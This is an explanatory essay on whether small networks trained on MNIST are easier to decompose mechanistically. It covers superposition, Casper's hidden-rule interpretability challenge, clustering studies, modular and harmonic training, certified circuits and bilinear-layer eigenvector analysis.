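# Whether smaller models and simpler datasets such as MNIST make network circuits easier to decompose

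## What does it mean to decompose a network, and why start with MNIST?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them, that a training procedure adjusts. Nobody writes down what any one of those numbers is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the procedure a trained network uses to get from an input to an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Decomposing a network, in this sense, means splitting its computation into parts that a person can understand one at a time and that together reproduce what the network does.

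Researchers have not settled how to decompose a network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still describes the best way as "not obvious". Many people therefore begin with a small network and simple data, which for images usually means MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The evidence that this makes decomposition easier is more mixed than one would expect.

### Neurons, weights and two sets of pictures

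A neuron is one unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function to get a single output. The usual function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the inputs are the pixels of a small picture, a neuron with positive weights down the middle and negative weights on both sides gives a large output for the upright stroke of a 1. It gives zero for the ring of a 0, because the ink falls on the negative weights. Neurons are arranged in layers. The last layer of a digit classifier has ten output neurons, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the highest output. Any layer between the pixels and the output neurons is a hidden layer.

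MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. US Census Bureau employees and high-school students wrote the digits, which are scaled to a standard size and centred on a blank background. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who made the dataset, recommend it in *THE MNIST DATABASE* to people who want to try out methods on real data without much preparation. Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses it repeatedly as a problem that doesn't need much computing power. It is also an easy problem by now. A classifier with no hidden layer gets about 88 percent of the test digits right, one with a hidden layer of 800 neurons gets 98.4 percent, and the best networks get more than 99.7 percent.

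MNIST is usually contrasted with ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and image search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) puts the full collection at 14,197,122 images, but most classifiers train on a subset of 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. That subset has about 21 times as many training images as MNIST and a hundred times as many classes, 120 of which are breeds of dog. The labelled object fills on average only about a third of the frame, and the rest shows other things in the scene, such as grass, furniture and people.

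The networks differ in size as well, though by less than one might guess. A network's size is usually the number of its parameters, meaning its weights and biases. The simplest MNIST classifier connects each of the 784 pixels to each of the ten output neurons:

784 × 10 + 10 = 7,850 parameters.

With a hidden layer of 512 neurons in between, the count becomes

(784 × 512 + 512) + (512 × 10 + 10) = 407,050 parameters.

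InceptionV1 is a 22-layer ImageNet classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it in that year's ImageNet competition under the name GoogLeNet. PyTorch's documentation lists 6,624,904 parameters for its *googlenet* model. InceptionV1 was the standard "large" network of early circuit research, but it is only about sixteen times the size of an ordinary digit classifier and is tiny compared with current language models.

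InceptionV1 can be that small because it uses convolution. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, which is 192 times the input of an MNIST network. Connecting all of them to a hidden layer of 512 neurons would take 77 million weights. A convolutional neuron takes input from only one small patch, and the network applies the same weights to every patch of the picture. For example, a neuron with a 5 by 5 grid of weights might respond to a short slanting stroke. The grid fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an MNIST digit, so 25 weights and a bias are enough to map the slanting strokes across the whole image. Counting all the copies of such a neuron as one, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which an article in the online journal Distill described as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

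### Features, circuits, and why a neuron is often the wrong part

Whether neurons are the natural parts of a network depends on what they respond to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a function that turns an input into a single number, and they look for features among the directions in a layer. If *a*(*x*) is the list of outputs that a layer's neurons give for the picture *x*, and *v* is a list of fixed coefficients, then the feature's value is *v* · *a*(*x*), a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. In the simplest case, only one neuron has a nonzero coefficient, and that neuron is the ear detector.

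A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in the later half of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues traced its inputs and found positive weights from window detectors at the top of its input patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Once one knows what the earlier neurons respond to, one can read the weights as a description of a car.

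Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 possible links between those meanings, and the weight alone does not show which of them matter.

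Superposition is the leading explanation. In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 no longer has a clean car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron. A network can do this a great deal because a layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on small ReLU networks, using synthetic data whose features the experimenters had chosen. When the features were sparse, so that only a few were active at a time, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. A textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)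 concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

If the features overlap in this way, something has to pull them apart again, and the most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller kind of network with one very wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to rewrite the activity of a layer as

*a*(*x*) ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … ,

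where each *d* is a direction from a long learned list and nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero for any given picture. Applied to the layer with the cat-and-car neuron, it would ideally yield one item for cat faces and a separate one for the fronts of cars, each with its own direction across many neurons. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this ideal often fails. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the list depends on the data that the autoencoder saw.

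### The argument for starting small

A researcher has good reason to prefer a network with 512 hidden neurons to one with 10,000, because one person can look at every neuron and test an explanation of the whole network. Studies of larger models tend to cover only a small part of the network.

The weights are also unusually easy to look at. Of the digit classifier's 407,050 parameters, 401,408 are weights that connect directly to pixels. The 784 weights of each hidden neuron can therefore be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture, bright where ink raises the neuron's output and dark where ink lowers it. In InceptionV1, only the first layer's weights can be viewed this way. Its 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, hold 9,408 weights, about one in seven hundred of the network's total. Every other weight connects neurons to neurons, and can't be interpreted until someone has worked out what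 those neurons respond to.

An MNIST network also trains in minutes, so a researcher can train fifty of them from different random starting weights and check whether an explanation of one holds for the rest, or change only the width. Sharkey and colleagues include low cost and the availability of such copies among the qualities a "model organism" for the field should have, by analogy with the fruit fly in genetics.

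Perhaps the best reason to start with a small network is that researchers can plant a known mechanism in it and check whether a method recovers it. Ordinary networks have no known correct explanation to check against. Researchers can set a small network's weights by hand, or train it on digits relabelled by a rule they choose, such as "yes" whenever there is ink in the top left corner. Setting the weights is the stricter test, since a network trained on relabelled digits may find another way to produce the same labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses toy models with known mechanisms for this purpose, including mechanisms that do not line up with single neurons. Failure on such a test is more informative than success. If a method misses a planted rule, there is little reason to trust it on a network where nothing was planted, but a method that recovers the rule may succeed largely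 because the toy model is simple.

This is a strong case, but it combines three premises, any of which could be false while the others hold: that fewer parts make for a shorter explanation, that simpler data makes for simpler features, and that what researchers learn from the small case applies to the large one.

A smaller network has fewer parts to understand if the parts are neurons and each neuron does one thing. If the network stores features in superposition, shrinking it may leave nearly as many features with less room to keep them apart, so they become more tangled. This may be related to a report that tiny image networks are hard to interpret.

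A network doesn't have to use the features people see in images, so it may not use the strokes that make digits look simpler to us than dogs' heads. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A network has even less need for human-recognisable features on MNIST, where weighing single pixels with no hidden layer gets 88 percent of the digits right. It can classify most digits without detecting anything like a loop or a crossbar. However, most strokes appear in a large share of the digits, and the theory of superposition predicts that frequent features are the ones represented in clean directions. Only experiments can show which of these effects is larger.

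The premise about transfer relies on universality, Olah and colleagues' hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) argue in *Unboxing the Black Box* that if universality is true, knowledge may transfer from toy models to the largest ones. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several network designs and in networks trained on a second dataset, Places365. All of these networks were for natural photographs, so they provide little evidence about transfer from digits to photographs. Methods might transfer even where findings do not, and a tool debugged on digits could still be useful elsewhere. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field that concentrates on toy models could reward methods that work only on those models.

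The 512-neuron digit classifier and InceptionV1 differ in size, in the complexity of their data and in design (InceptionV1 uses convolution instead of full connection and has 22 layers instead of two). If one proves easier to interpret, that result alone doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### A description people can follow, or a replacement that works

Whether one network is "easier to decompose" than another also depends on what counts as a successful decomposition. One standard is that people can understand the description, for example that one neuron detects wheels and another detects windows. The other is that the description is faithful, meaning it reproduces the network's behavior when used in the network's place. A description can meet either standard without meeting the other.

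A decomposition can be easy to interpret without fully reproducing what the network does. Many of the features that sparse autoencoders find are easy to name, yet when researchers replaced the real activity inside OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. On MNIST, a replacement can match a network's accuracy without explaining how the network works. A program that compares each new digit with stored training digits can get below 1 percent error, which beats many small networks. Matching accuracy is therefore a weak test on easy data. The replacement should also make the same mistakes on the same pictures, or predict what happens when somebody edits the weights.

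Both standards came up in 2019, in the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The post described Olah's hope of turning a network into faithful code that people can understand, though the code might be enormous. Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant identical in every output or only right about the important elements. Dai suggested testing whether anyone could reverse-engineer a toy network of perhaps 100 neurons that solves some toy problem, and asked what the earliest meaningful test would be if that wasn't one.

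Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum, since even rounding errors make exact identity nearly impossible. Goh's working definition was an interpretable network that can act as a "drop-in replacement" for the original with no effect on final accuracy. Goh allowed rounding the weights and removing (ablating) those that make no difference to accuracy, but ruled out interpretable approximations of the network. This is a demanding standard, because most readable descriptions are approximations.

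Goh did not give an opinion on the toy network. Goh wrote that the team was already working through the problem on "a fairly sophisticated vision model" and was making progress. So some of the people who did most to establish the study of circuits did not start with a small network. Two years later, in a text for a call for research proposals, Olah estimated that InceptionV1 was about 30 percent reverse-engineered. That figure is a share of neurons, so it measures how much of the network people could describe, not how much they could replace. Olah added that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network, large or small.

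## What has been worked out inside ordinary small networks trained on MNIST?

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, set a test much like the one Wei Dai had asked for in 2019. Casper thought researchers in the field were choosing problems that were too easy, often ones they already knew how to solve. So Casper made up a rule that gives every MNIST image a yes or no label, trained a small convolutional network on those labels, and challenged people to recover the rule from the network. Casper and Neel Nanda, a fellow researcher, promised $750 to a charity of the first solver's choice. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it at a hackathon, and their solution is still one of the clearest examples of what people can and can't learn from an ordinary small image network.

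### Recovering a secret labelling rule

Casper's rule gives about half the images the label 1 and the rest the label 0. The labels don't directly depend on which digit an image shows. The network was trained on 50,000 images and got 95.58 percent of the test images right. Solvers had the network and the images, but not the labels. They also had four hints: the labels are binary, the network has that accuracy, the rule can be stated in one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 "may be helpful".

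Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started at the output. The network's last hidden layer has 200 neurons, which feed two output neurons, one per label. Only the difference between the two outputs affects the answer, so they subtracted one output neuron's weights from the other's. This gave 200 coefficients, which show how strongly each hidden neuron pushes the answer towards label 1. This was the only step that used the weights alone.

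They then ran the images through the network and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the 200 outputs for each image to two numbers. These two numbers captured roughly 90 percent of the variation. On a plot, the images formed a V, with those labelled 0 near the corner and those labelled 1 along the two arms, so there seemed to be two different ways for an image to get the label 1.

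To find out what the arms meant, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until a chosen neuron or direction responds as strongly as possible. The images for the arms were hard to interpret, but those for single neurons were clearer. Many showed a 1, and many others showed something like the photographic negative of a 1. One arm depended mostly on the first kind of neuron and the other on the second. Every neuron that mattered pushed towards label 1, which suggested that label 0 was the default.

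They then made progress by adding the hint, a picture of a 1, to the plot, where it was the furthest point out on one arm. The furthest image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them. Eventually they tried the negative of the hint picture, and it fell on the second arm.

What remained was to find a formula, which took some trial and error. Let *x* be the list of an image's pixel values and *c* the hint picture, with *c* scaled to run from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up gives *x* · *c*, a measure of similarity to the 1. Similarity to the negative is *x* · (1 − *c*). The difference between them is

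*x* · *c* − *x* · (1 − *c*) = 2 *x* · (*c* − ½),

so one score, *s* = *x* · (*c* − ½), is enough. The image gets label 0 if −17,305 < *s* < −7,762 and label 1 otherwise. About 17,000 images lie above the band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. Casper confirmed that they had found the right rule.

"Similar to a 1 or to its negative" is a slightly generous description of this formula. Wherever *c* is close to 0 or 1, the score is half the ink on the stroke of the hint picture minus half the ink elsewhere. Both thresholds are negative, so an image can count as "similar to a 1" just by having little ink outside the stroke. That must be common, since 17,000 images far outnumber the 1s in a dataset of 60,000 images and ten roughly equal classes. It also makes sense that a 0 was at the end of the other arm, because a thick 0 has a lot of ink where the 1 has none.

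### How much of the network the rule explains

The formula gives the same answer as the network on 96.2 percent of images. This is about as high as one could expect, because the network doesn't follow Casper's rule perfectly. For the same reason, we can learn little from the formula about the network's mistakes. If the formula is the rule that produced the labels, the images on which it and the network disagree are the ones the network gets wrong.

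Agreement on the answers doesn't show that the network gets them in the proposed way, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also intervened on the neurons. They sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting a group's outputs to zero didn't work as a test, because the detectors for the negative normally rest below zero, and raising them to zero pushed almost every image to label 1. They instead removed neurons by setting each one to the lowest value it takes on any image. Removing the 48 detectors of the 1 then reduced the network to chance on images similar to the 1 and barely affected images similar to the negative, while removing the 31 detectors of the negative did the reverse.

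Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's output with its output on a different image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. A useless neuron can take its value from any image. A detector of the 1 that should be inactive can take its value from any image on which it should also be inactive, while one that should be active takes its value from an image with nearly the same score. When they did this to all 200 neurons at once, the network still gave its original answer on 93 to 94 percent of images, so around 6 percent of its behaviour doesn't fit the explanation.

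That figure covers only the last hidden layer. The explanation doesn't cover how the weights of the convolutional layers below produce the two similarity measurements, or why the network uses 48 neurons to detect one template. The solvers needed the images for the V-shaped plot and for every test, and they probably wouldn't have found the template without the hint. Later work recovered the same rule from the weights alone, but in a network with a different kind of layer.

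Casper's second challenge, posted at the same time, used a transformer, the design behind current language models, trained on a secret yes/no rule about pairs of whole numbers. The transformer got 97.27 percent of its test pairs right, slightly better than the image network. According to *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, Casper marked the challenge as solved only with an asterisk, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had not found the rule. They had instead made a strong case that nobody could feasibly extract it, since the network seemed to label points by interpolating from others nearby. A network can therefore be accurate on a rule without necessarily containing that rule in a form someone could find.

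### Do digit networks fall into groups of neurons?

Before the challenge, Casper had worked with a group that asked a more modest question about ordinary digit classifiers, which have no planted rule. The group asked whether the neurons fall into clusters that a person could study one at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of each connection between neurons by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. They then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, using an algorithm that favors keeping strong connections inside clusters. For each cluster, they added up the connection strengths of all its neurons and calculated the share of that sum that comes from connections leaving the cluster. They reported the total of these shares over all the clusters, and dividing it by 12 gives the average. Twelve random groups of equal size would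 average around 92 percent.

Any network with a few large weights and many small ones will look somewhat clustered, so the researchers compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and pruned some until 90 percent of their weights were zero. The larger networks in the table are VGG and ResNet models, two families of convolutional image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

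| Network | Connection strength leaving the average cluster | Same, after shuffling | Networks more clustered than every shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 85.6% | 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
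| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 73.7% | 69.0% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1 of 1 |

The fully connected MNIST networks, which have four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 98 percent accuracy, are more clustered than chance, but only barely unless they are pruned. Even after dropout and pruning, more than two thirds of the average cluster's connection strength goes outside the cluster. Small convolutional networks trained on the same digits show no such structure, except when trained with a penalty on large weights and left unpruned. All six ImageNet classifiers tested were more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Among the convolutional networks, then, the small ones trained on simple data were less modular than the large ones trained on photographs.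 However, the two groups differ in size, data and training, and the gap between several ImageNet models and their shuffled copies is under one percentage point.

An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), comes closer to changing only the data. It shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 by 28 grey pixels to match the format of the MNIST digits, and compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Clustering did not increase steadily as the data got simpler. On MNIST, 7 of 10 networks trained without dropout were more clustered than all their shuffled versions. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes and is harder to classify, all 10 were. On CIFAR-10 only 1 of 10 was, but those networks reached just 42 percent accuracy, so they may not have learned enough to develop much structure.

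It's also unclear whether the clusters correspond to parts a person would recognise. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled versions, about as much as networks trained on real digits. Clustering evidently doesn't require a task with meaningful sub-tasks, though these do seem to help. The group also trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, so that separate neurons could process each half. These networks had more distinct clusters than networks shown two digits of the same class.

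Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what the clusters do. They removed the part of a cluster that lies in one layer and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In the fully connected MNIST networks, unusually many clusters were important. But the average drop in accuracy from removing a cluster ranged from about a fifth smaller to a quarter larger than the drop from removing a random group, depending on how the algorithm formed the clusters. The damage was also spread more evenly over the ten digits than the damage from random groups, which is strong evidence against the idea that different clusters handle different digits.

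Some clusters may specialise in visual patterns that several digits share. Hod and colleagues looked for this by designing a single image to excite a whole cluster as much as possible. In the fully connected MNIST networks, such an image excited clusters at most about 5 percent more than random groups. The difference in VGG networks was about 10 to 20 percent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, clusters based on correlations between neurons' activity were excited roughly twice as much as random groups. The method can flag a group of neurons worth studying, but it doesn't identify what the group does.

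### Training a network to be easier to look at

If ordinary training leaves a digit network so entangled, one can change the training and keep the layers. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, call their version brain-inspired modular training. Connections in a brain cost energy and space in proportion to their length, whereas an artificial network pays nothing for connecting any two neurons in neighbouring layers. Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and added a wiring cost to the quantity that training minimises:

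total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over all weights of length × |weight|),

plus a similar cost for the biases. The factor λ sets how much wiring matters. From time to time the procedure also swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, if this shortens the wiring. A swap leaves the network's answers unchanged.

In one MNIST experiment, researchers laid out each layer as a flat grid, with the pixels in their normal places, and stacked the layers in three dimensions. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, which means about 200 mistakes instead of 150 on 10,000 test images, but the connections thinned out enough that the main ones were visible in a drawing. The network dropped its connections to pixels near the border, which are always blank. Only 38 neurons in the first hidden layer kept large weights. Drawn as images, their weights showed patterns that were more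 complex than simple edges and covered larger parts of the digit. The output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the two digits look alike and use some of the same neurons.

The drawing also showed that most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive. With these weights, the network recognises an 8 largely by the absence of patterns that an 8 shouldn't contain, a strategy Liu and colleagues call "pattern mismatching". They didn't know why this happens or whether other networks do it.

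The researchers tested this hypothesis about a digit classifier far less than their explanations of simpler networks. For a toy task with two input numbers, the same training left six useful hidden neurons. They removed the remaining weights one at a time, showed what each contributed, and wrote out the whole network as a formula. For MNIST, they provided pictures of the 38 features and counts of positive and negative weights, but did not list what each feature detects or write out a formula. They also said it was unclear whether the method would work at larger scale. Follow-up work has mostly gone in other directions. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combined the method with software that searches for circuits, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) adapted it to reinforcement learning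 and added ways to find the modules automatically.

Changing the training loss can make even a network with no hidden layer easier to interpret. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compared two such networks, each with only 7,840 weights. One used the standard loss and reached 92.50 percent accuracy. The other used a loss that draws each digit's weights towards a typical image of that digit, and reached 92.49 percent. The second network's weights look like digits and are almost exactly zero around the border. The first network's weights are much harder to interpret and are not zero at the border. Part of the reason is probably that standard training leaves weights attached to always-blank pixels at their random starting values, because those weights don't affect the network's output on the training images. Some of what makes a small network's weights hard to interpret may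 therefore be leftover noise that plays no part in the computation.

### Finding the neurons that are enough for an answer

More recent work on ordinary MNIST networks has tended to look for the neurons behind particular answers. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) studied a version of LeNet, a classic convolutional digit classifier, that was more than 99 percent accurate. The method scores how strongly each neuron's activity counts as a reason for each digit, and tests the scores by intervening on a hidden layer. One version of the intervention succeeded every time for nine of the ten digits, while a second succeeded only about 60 percent of the time for seven of them.

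The most rigorous results come from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. For them, a circuit in an MNIST network is a subset of its neurons that gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network when every other neuron is stuck at a fixed value, such as zero. The usual way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time and check on sample images that the outputs barely change. A circuit that passes on those images may still fail if someone alters a few pixels slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan therefore require

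‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every image *z* within a distance ε of the chosen images,

where *f*_G is the full network, *f*_C is the circuit and δ is the permitted error. Nobody can check infinitely many images one by one. Instead, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verification program to prove a limit on how far the two outputs can differ.

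Circuits found by sampling had 12.6 neurons on average, and only about 19 percent of them stayed within the permitted error throughout the neighbourhood. The certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons and all of them stayed within it, by construction, but the search took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Hadad and colleagues also ran the method on CIFAR-10, where 46.5 percent of sampled circuits stayed within the permitted error and a certified search took about 50 minutes. The results for the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because the CIFAR-10 circuits consist of whole convolutional filters. Verification programs can't yet handle the largest networks, so a small network is a real advantage for this kind of analysis.

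A certified circuit is only a limited explanation of a network. Each one covers a batch of images and their close neighbours, and different batches can have different circuits. It identifies neurons that are enough to produce the answer, but not what any of them detects. Other sets of neurons may also be enough. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two binary inputs, whose output always equals the second input. One neuron that copies the second input reproduces the output perfectly. So does a pair of other neurons, one carrying the first input and the other carrying whether the two inputs differ. Both circuits are exactly faithful, but they suggest different explanations of how the network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that small trained networks can also have many valid circuits and many valid interpretations of those circuits.

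Researchers have recovered a rule for Casper's network and tested an explanation of its last hidden layer, which is the closest any of this work comes to a full account. In ordinary classifiers of the ten digits, they have found loose groups of neurons, pictures of first-layer features, and small sets of neurons that are enough for particular answers. None of these findings gives a procedure that a person could follow from the pixels to the network's answer.

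## What can be read from the weights when the network uses bilinear layers?

ReLU is a large part of why nobody has traced an ordinary digit classifier from pixels to answer. ReLU sets some neurons to zero, so the effect of any weight depends on which neurons the image switches on. A hidden layer of 512 neurons has up to 2⁵¹² on/off patterns, and the network computes a different weighted sum of the pixels for each one. People can't tell from the weights alone which patterns matter, so they run images through the network.

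Pearce, Dooms and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the network in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). Following a 2023 suggestion by Lee Sharkey, they removed the ReLU and had each hidden neuron multiply two weighted sums instead. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a fully connected network of the kind described so far.)

### One output as a sum of squares

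A bilinear layer has two tables of weights, *W* and *V*. For an input *x* it computes

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*),

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If *w* is a neuron's row of weights in *W* and *w*′ is its row in *V*, the neuron's output is (*w* · *x*)(*w*′ · *x*). Multiplied out, this is a sum over pairs of inputs, in which the pair *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ has the coefficient *w*ᵢ*w*′ⱼ. Nothing switches on or off, so the same formula holds for every picture.

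The output neuron for a digit adds up the hidden neurons, each with a weight *u*. The result is still a sum over pairs of inputs:

output = *x*ᵀ*Qx* = Σ *Q*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, where *Q* = Σ *u* *w* *w*′ᵀ, summed over the hidden neurons.

Each digit has its own table *Q*, which Pearce and colleagues call an interaction matrix. For 784 pixels, the table has 614,656 entries, which is far too many to inspect, but two facts from linear algebra make it manageable.

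Part of *Q* has no effect on *x*ᵀ*Qx*. Since *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ and *x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ are the same number, only the sum *Q*ᵢⱼ + *Q*ⱼᵢ matters, and we can replace both entries by their average. This keeps the symmetric part of *Q*, ½(*Q* + *Q*ᵀ), and drops the antisymmetric part, *A* = ½(*Q* − *Q*ᵀ). The antisymmetric part contributes nothing because transposing the number *x*ᵀ*Ax* leaves it unchanged but flips the sign of *A*, so *x*ᵀ*Ax* = −*x*ᵀ*Ax* and must be zero.

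The other is the spectral theorem. For any symmetric matrix there is a set of perpendicular directions of length one, its eigenvectors *v*ᵢ, each with a number λᵢ called its eigenvalue, such that

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = λ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)² + … .

There are no cross terms, meaning products of one eigenvector's match with another's, so each term can be understood on its own. Each term is based on the square of how well the picture matches *v*ᵢ, and it counts for or against the digit depending on the sign of λᵢ.

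Two pixels are enough to see this at work. Suppose a single neuron multiplies the first pixel by the second, so that the output is *x*₁*x*₂. Its symmetric *Q* has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the two other places. The eigenvalues are +½, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for the direction (1, −1)/√2. For the picture *x* = (3, 1), the first match is 4/√2, whose square is 8, and the second is 2/√2, whose square is 2. The output is

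½ × 8 − ½ × 2 = 3,

which is indeed 3 × 1. The product has become "how much ink there is in total" minus "how unequal the two pixels are".

Together, the terms equal the layer's output exactly, so this decomposition is faithful by construction, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves some error. It is still unclear whether people can understand the terms and whether there are few enough to examine.

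### Digits and clothes

The networks that Pearce and colleagues trained consist of a linear embedding, which turns the 784 pixels into a few hundred numbers, then a bilinear layer and ten output neurons. The embedding is linear, so any eigenvector can be translated back into a 28 by 28 picture with positive and negative regions. Because of the squaring, an image gets a large value if its ink falls on either the positive regions or the negative ones. If the ink falls on both, the two contributions cancel.

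For MNIST, the most important positive eigenvector of each digit either resembles a typical example of the digit or picks out a curve specific to it. For the 5, the first two respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they mostly respond to signs of a different digit. For instance, the first one for the 4 covers a spot where extra ink would probably make the digit a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors look less like whole objects and more like detectors for particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

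These terms can also explain individual classifications. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors counted least against 5. The network mistook a 2 for a 7 because its flat top stroke and steep diagonal fit the main eigenvector for 7 better than the curved strokes expected of a 2. The first case resembles the "pattern mismatching" that Liu, Gan and Tegmark noticed in their ReLU network, but in the bilinear network one can calculate how much each pattern contributed.

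Few of the terms matter. An earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, out of 300, and lost less than 1 percent in accuracy. The later paper reports a loss of about 0.01 percent from keeping a handful, which would be a single image in a test set of 10,000. The papers' models differ somewhat, but the more cautious figure of less than 1 percent seems safer to rely on. Both figures measure only accuracy, which is a weak test on MNIST.

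The eigenvectors are also fairly reproducible. Pearce and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and compared their top eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, and generally rose with the size of the network. The best matches between a network of width 30 and one of width 300 reached only 0.5 to 0.6, though some still looked alike. Narrower networks tend to have fewer important eigenvectors, but those eigenvectors depend more on the particular training run.

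### What noise does to the pictures

The eigenvectors look like digits only if the training encourages it. Otherwise, many of them put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where there is almost never ink. These large weights are a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has learned chance features of its training data, probably from a few unusual images. Most ways of checking for overfitting need fresh test images, but here it is visible in the weights.

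The most effective remedy was to add random noise to every training image. As the noise increased, the edge pixels faded and the eigenvectors looked more like digits, although too much noise lowers accuracy. In the workshop paper, adding noise between all the layers raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the eigenvectors cleaner still and returned accuracy to about its level without noise or weight decay. So networks that recognise digits equally well can differ greatly in how easy their weights are to interpret.

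Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether noise also leaves fewer eigenvectors to study. Their main text links more noise to fewer important eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors while making each one cleaner. Weight decay reduced that number, so the two techniques are complementary in practice.

In a side experiment that changed little besides the data, Pearce and colleagues shifted the normally centred MNIST digits by up to seven pixels in each direction during training. The features then split into several copies that detected the same pattern in different places, and the number of important eigenvectors rose. Ten eigenvectors per digit are presumably enough partly because MNIST digits are centred. In this respect, simpler data makes the network easier to decompose.

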